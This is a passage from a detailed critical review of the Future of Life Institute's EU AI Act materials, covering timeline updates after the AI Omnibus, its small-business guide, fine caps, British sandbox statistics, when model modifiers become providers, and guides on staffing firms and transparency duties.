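Other publishers added the new dates sooner. The Knowledge Centre Data & Society, in Belgium, had them by 23 July, the day before the Omnibus was officially published. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) had them by 29 July. On the same day, the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) listed the high-risk postponement first among eight changes for companies.

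The European Commission took somewhat longer, but no more than two weeks. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* still had the original dates in early May and had the amended ones by 25 August. The Commission must have updated it by 10 August, because on that date the Latvian central bank's *Timeline for the application of the Artificial Intelligence Act* contained the Commission's new introduction word for word. The Austrian regulator RTR and the Belgian regulator BIPT have also adapted their timelines, RTR in *Time Frame & Realisation* and BIPT on its website.

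The Commission's version is now the best starting point for a company because it has only eight dates and explicitly mentions the Annex III rules. But it leaves out nearly all of the Commission's own deadlines, including those the Commission missed for the Code of Practice and the high-risk guidelines. FLI deserves credit for listing these deadlines, since they let outsiders hold the Commission to its duties, but its timeline would be better if it marked which ones were late.

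The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline combines the two approaches and cites an article for most entries, so it is the closest replacement for FLI's. However, it wrongly lists the guidelines on which systems are high-risk under August 2027. The Omnibus sets the deadline of 1 August 2027 for a different set of guidelines, on how the Act fits with existing product laws. It leaves the original deadline for the high-risk guidelines in place, so by the text of the law they are overdue.

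### Who has used FLI's dates

There are few open references to the timeline. Longterm Wiki lists it among the sources for its article on the AI Act. Its separate summary of FLI's page repeats the outdated date, saying that the Annex III rules become "fully applicable by August 2026". The summary also calls the timeline a "landmark regulatory approach", which praises the law but doesn't assess how well FLI explains it.

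The 2024 article may have influenced a French calendar, *AI Act*, which the industry association Hub France IA published in July 2024. In that calendar, the Commission reviews the prohibitions every year from month 12 and the list of high-risk systems at month 24. FLI had split the reviews in the same way, although the Act requires both every year. The two also agree on month 9 for codes of practice and month 18 for the monitoring template, but those deadlines are in the Act, so the agreement isn't evidence of influence. That both differ from the Act in the same way suggests a link, but both could have used a third source, since many summaries of the Act were available by then.

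In May 2026 a consultancy cited artificialintelligenceact.eu as its source for the postponed dates. It can't have taken them from the site's timeline, which showed the original dates on 13 May and still showed them in August. FLI's newsletter is a more plausible source, because it covers negotiations as they happen, but nothing confirms this. The consultancy may also have read the dates elsewhere and cited the site out of habit.

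## The small-business guide and other guides for companies

The Future of Life Institute has published several guides to help companies work out which rules apply to them. The most general one, *Small Businesses' Guide to the AI Act*, came out in February 2025. The latest known copy dates from 30 May 2026, two months before the AI Omnibus took effect.

FLI defines small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) by the EU's usual thresholds. A medium-sized company has fewer than 250 staff, and either a turnover below €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The limits are 50 staff and €10 million for a small company, and 10 staff and €2 million for a microenterprise. These figures are right, but FLI doesn't mention that a company generally has to include the staff and finances of its parent and subsidiaries, so a 30-person subsidiary of a car maker is not an SME.

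The guide covers six kinds of relief:

- regulatory sandboxes, with free and priority access for SMEs
- lower fees for conformity assessments (the checks a high-risk system must pass before sale)
- a voice in technical standards and in the Act's advisory forum
- simpler technical documentation, and training for SMEs
- dedicated channels for advice
- proportionate duties for small providers of general-purpose models

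FLI advertises the guide as "everything you need to know", but it mostly describes the support available to small businesses and says little about their duties. A firm that sells hiring software would learn that its paperwork will be simpler, but not what it has to document. Accountancy Europe's *The EU AI Act* (2025), a factsheet from the same month for accountants with small clients, covers the requirements and the support, and includes a checklist.

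The guide also gives little sense of how much the Act will affect small firms. In its *AI Act* SME test, also from February 2025, the Irish government expects the law to have little or no effect on many SMEs. Citing the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, it adds that small firms with high-risk systems would bear similar costs to large ones. FLI's guide opens by noting that the Act mentions SMEs 38 times and "industry" seven times, which is little help in judging how much the relief is worth.

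### Missing conditions

Most of FLI's statements match the Act as it stood in early 2025, but several leave out a condition.

| What FLI tells SMEs | What the original Act adds |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes are free of charge | Authorities may recover exceptional costs, if they do so fairly and proportionately (Article 58) |
| SMEs have priority access to sandboxes | Only those with a registered office or branch in the EU, and only if they meet the selection criteria (Article 62) |
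| National authorities will accept the simplified documentation form | Notified bodies, the independent assessors of high-risk systems, must accept it (Article 11) |
| Microenterprises may simplify parts of their quality management | Only if they have no partner or linked companies (Article 63) |
| The Commission will assess SMEs' compliance costs and work to lower them | A recital says it "should", which is not a binding duty |

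The condition on priority matters most because FLI addresses the guide to SMEs "in the EU and beyond". A start-up in Toronto with no European branch can still apply to a sandbox but is not entitled to priority.

The discount on assessment fees also doesn't help with most systems that have a use listed in Annex III, including hiring tools. Providers check these systems themselves instead of paying an outside assessor.

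FLI's opening list also mistakenly refers to "exemptions from administrative fees" in sandboxes, where the main text correctly refers to fines. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for infringements, though it remains liable for harm to others.

### Fines for small and large firms

The Act caps most fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. FLI explains this correctly but doesn't mention that the SME rule is in Article 99, which doesn't cover providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 caps those providers' fines at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, whatever the company's size. The Omnibus left this unchanged.

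Suppose three companies fail to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot. The cap for this breach is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The small company, with 40 staff and a turnover of €8 million, could be fined up to €240,000. The large one, with a turnover of €2 billion, could be fined up to €60 million. The third company is between them in size, with 500 staff and a turnover of €120 million. The table also covers two other kinds of breach.

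| Breach | Small firm (€8 million) | Mid-sized firm (€120 million) | Large firm (€2 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot rule | €240,000 | €3.6 million (€15 million before the Omnibus) | €60 million |
| Prohibited practice (€35 million or 7%) | €560,000 | €35 million | €140 million |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million | €15 million | €60 million |

These are maximums, and authorities must keep actual fines proportionate. Still, the small firm's cap in the last row is nearly twice its yearly turnover. FLI's guide has a section for small model providers, but such a provider could easily conclude from the guide that its maximum fine was €240,000.

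### Figures from the British sandbox

FLI cites two figures from the sandbox run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, to show what sandboxes can achieve. FLI says that companies that tested successfully there received "6.6 times higher fintech investment" and that the sandbox made authorisation 40% faster, but it gives no source for either figure.

The 40% matches a figure in the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), but that figure covers the regulator's whole innovation programme. Innovate had supported 686 firms by then, many with advice rather than a sandbox place. The FCA also admitted that it needed better data to compare these firms with similar firms it had not helped.

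The origin of the 6.6 figure is unknown, and it looks far too high as a measure of the sandbox's own effect. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), an independent study, used firms' different entry dates to estimate the British sandbox's effect. Entry increased the capital firms raised by 15% and their probability of raising any by 50%. On the first estimate, a firm that would otherwise have raised £1 million gets £1.15 million, not £6.6 million. The FCA quotes the study's figures in its *10 Year Anniversary* report. A raw comparison with other firms could still produce a figure near 6.6, because regulators choose promising firms and the figure counts only those that finished their tests.

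Even the sound estimates are of little use for judging AI sandboxes. A British financial firm typically needs the regulator's authorisation before it can trade, so a sandbox can shorten the wait. The AI Act has no general licence, so the maker of a hiring tool has no such wait to shorten. The effect on investment may carry over better. The study attributes it partly to investors knowing more about the firms, and an authority's written report on an AI system could also inform investors.

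### What had aged, and what the Omnibus changed

In May 2026 the guide still described the Code of Practice as "currently being drafted", ten months after the Code was published, and treated the second draft as the current one. Based on that draft, FLI also promised SMEs separate performance indicators. The guide does give a date, February 2025, for its count of 15 models above the systemic-risk threshold, which comes from the research group Epoch. But a list with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.0 Ultra as examples was of little use to anyone choosing a model in 2026.

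The Omnibus then changed much of what the guide describes. It gave special treatment to a second group, small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the SME limits but employ fewer than 750 people and stay under a limit on turnover or balance sheet. Lawmakers explain in the Official Journal that these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and that growing companies need a smoother transition. If a company with a turnover of €45 million grows from 240 staff to 260, its maximum fine for breaking the chatbot rule now stays at €1.35 million, whereas under the old rules it could have risen to €15 million.

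Small mid-caps can also use the simplified documentation form, and authorities must consider their size when judging their quality management. But according to the amending text on the Future of Life Institute's site, the lower cap doesn't apply to prohibited practices, and small mid-caps get neither free nor priority access to national sandboxes. They do get priority, along with SMEs, in a new EU-level sandbox that the AI Office may set up.

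For SMEs themselves, the main gain is in quality management, the internal procedures that every provider of a high-risk system must have. All SMEs without partner or linked companies can now simplify parts of these procedures, which only microenterprises could do before. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to meet the AI literacy duty. *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), from the industry association ACT, welcomes the amendments for addressing several of its members' concerns. ACT is not a neutral judge, since it had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. The postponement of the high-risk duties probably helps small firms more than any of these changes, although national sandboxes may now arrive a year later too.

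### Building on someone else's model

The guide's most practical advice is for the many firms that build products on models such as GPT. FLI tells them that it doesn't matter whether the model poses systemic risks and that "the only thing that matters is the intended use of their AI system". This is reassuring, and nearly right, for a firm that connects an unmodified model to a customer-service chatbot. The appliedAI Institute, a German research institute, agrees that a system's risk class depends only on its intended purpose, but adds that a company must also settle who is responsible for the system, a step FLI skips.

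The first of two ways a firm can take on more responsibilities is by changing what a system is used for. CERRE's think-tank paper *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system designed for a harmless use can become high-risk when somebody repurposes it. If a recruitment agency sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants, the agency may become the provider of a high-risk system, even if the chatbot's maker never intended that use. The maker must then help with documentation and technical access, and since the Omnibus it can be fined for refusing. The maker doesn't have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses, but the agency still has a provider's duties.

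The other way is to change the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, published after FLI wrote the guide, a firm is presumed to become a model provider if its modification takes at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few small firms will come close to that. Computing power rises roughly in line with the amount of training text, so a firm modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) would need to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach the threshold. A company that retrains the model on 100 million tokens of its own documents falls short by a factor of 50,000.

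In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a guest post on FLI's site, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) cover all this better. They stress that the threshold is only indicative, because some modifications that take little compute change a model's behaviour a lot. Following the researchers Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, they count training a small model on a larger one's answers and disabling safeguards by altering parameters as potentially substantial modifications. Writing new instructions or connecting a document database usually isn't substantial. They suggest that firms either document every modification as a precaution or take on provider duties only when the model's behaviour or risks clearly change.

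One of their cases is an IT company that sells a platform of GPT-4 chatbots under its own name. It concluded that it was not a model provider because it had changed only the bots' instructions and the documents they could search, and had excluded high-risk uses. That seems right, but the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) argues that a company that puts a modified model itself on the market under its own name or trademark can become responsible for it, even if the modification falls below the threshold. A start-up that lightly retrains an open model and releases it under a new name should therefore be careful.

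The second case is less convincing. Unique AI, a Swiss company, sells banks a platform on which AI agents do research and customer checks, and considers itself a distributor rather than a provider in most set-ups. But it adds its own functions to the models it uses, which looks a lot like developing a system. A law firm gave the company an opinion on its position, but the company's data compliance officer co-wrote the post.

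FLI's advice still suits most small firms, as long as they also check their role. It has one newer gap, because the ban on sexual deepfakes requires the maker of an image app to look beyond the app's intended use.

### Staffing firms and transparency

Nazareth & Partners, a consultancy that advises staffing agencies, wrote *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026) as a guest post for the Future of Life Institute in March. It is far more concrete than the small-business guide. The consultancy advises agencies to list every AI tool that affects candidates or workers, identify its provider, question the vendor, name trained people to oversee it and draft notices for candidates. The post also states the rule on profiling correctly, unlike the institute's high-level summary.

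Its account of fines is worse. It gives the cap for deployers as €15 million or 3% of turnover, "whichever is higher", and omits the exception for SMEs, although many staffing agencies are small. For an agency with a turnover of €8 million, that overstates the maximum more than sixtyfold. It also says each tool will need technical documentation and bias testing, and only later explains that much of this is the vendor's responsibility. And it doesn't warn agencies that they can become providers by repurposing a general chatbot.

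The post gave 2 August 2026 as the deadline and dismissed talk of a delay because the Omnibus was "a proposal, not enacted law". That was fair in March, but the text was still the same on 20 June, even though negotiators had agreed in May to postpone the deadline. There is no known version revised after July.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Practical Guide to Article 50* covers the Act's transparency rules. The rules on chatbots and on marking AI-generated content apply to providers. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, and must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. On 27 August 2026 the institute still advertised the guide as covering what companies "must do by August 2026". That date was still right for most of these duties, because the Omnibus extended the deadline only for marking content from systems already on the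 market.

The order of FLI's article list suggests that the guide came out between March and June. If so, it predates the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. Companies should now read the guidelines first. It is unclear whether FLI has revised the guide to reflect them.

### Slight reuse

Few others seem to have used these guides. ScrutinEyes' newsletter piece *Article 50, checked* lists the transparency guide among the analyses its writers consulted, along with one by a law firm. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Compliance Deadline Looms*, an item for Irish staffing firms, names the site as its source and repeats the August 2026 deadline. Feedbagel's *Small Businesses' Guide to the AI Act* is just an automatic feed entry with FLI's title and subtitle.

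RegImpact's *Small Businesses’ Guide to the AI Act* (2025), a page on a compliance-tracking site, presents FLI's guide as a law. It explains "what this rule actually says" and tells founders to set aside one or two weeks for the initial work on a high-risk product. None of that advice is in FLI's guide, and the page leaves out the relief for small businesses, which is what the guide is about.
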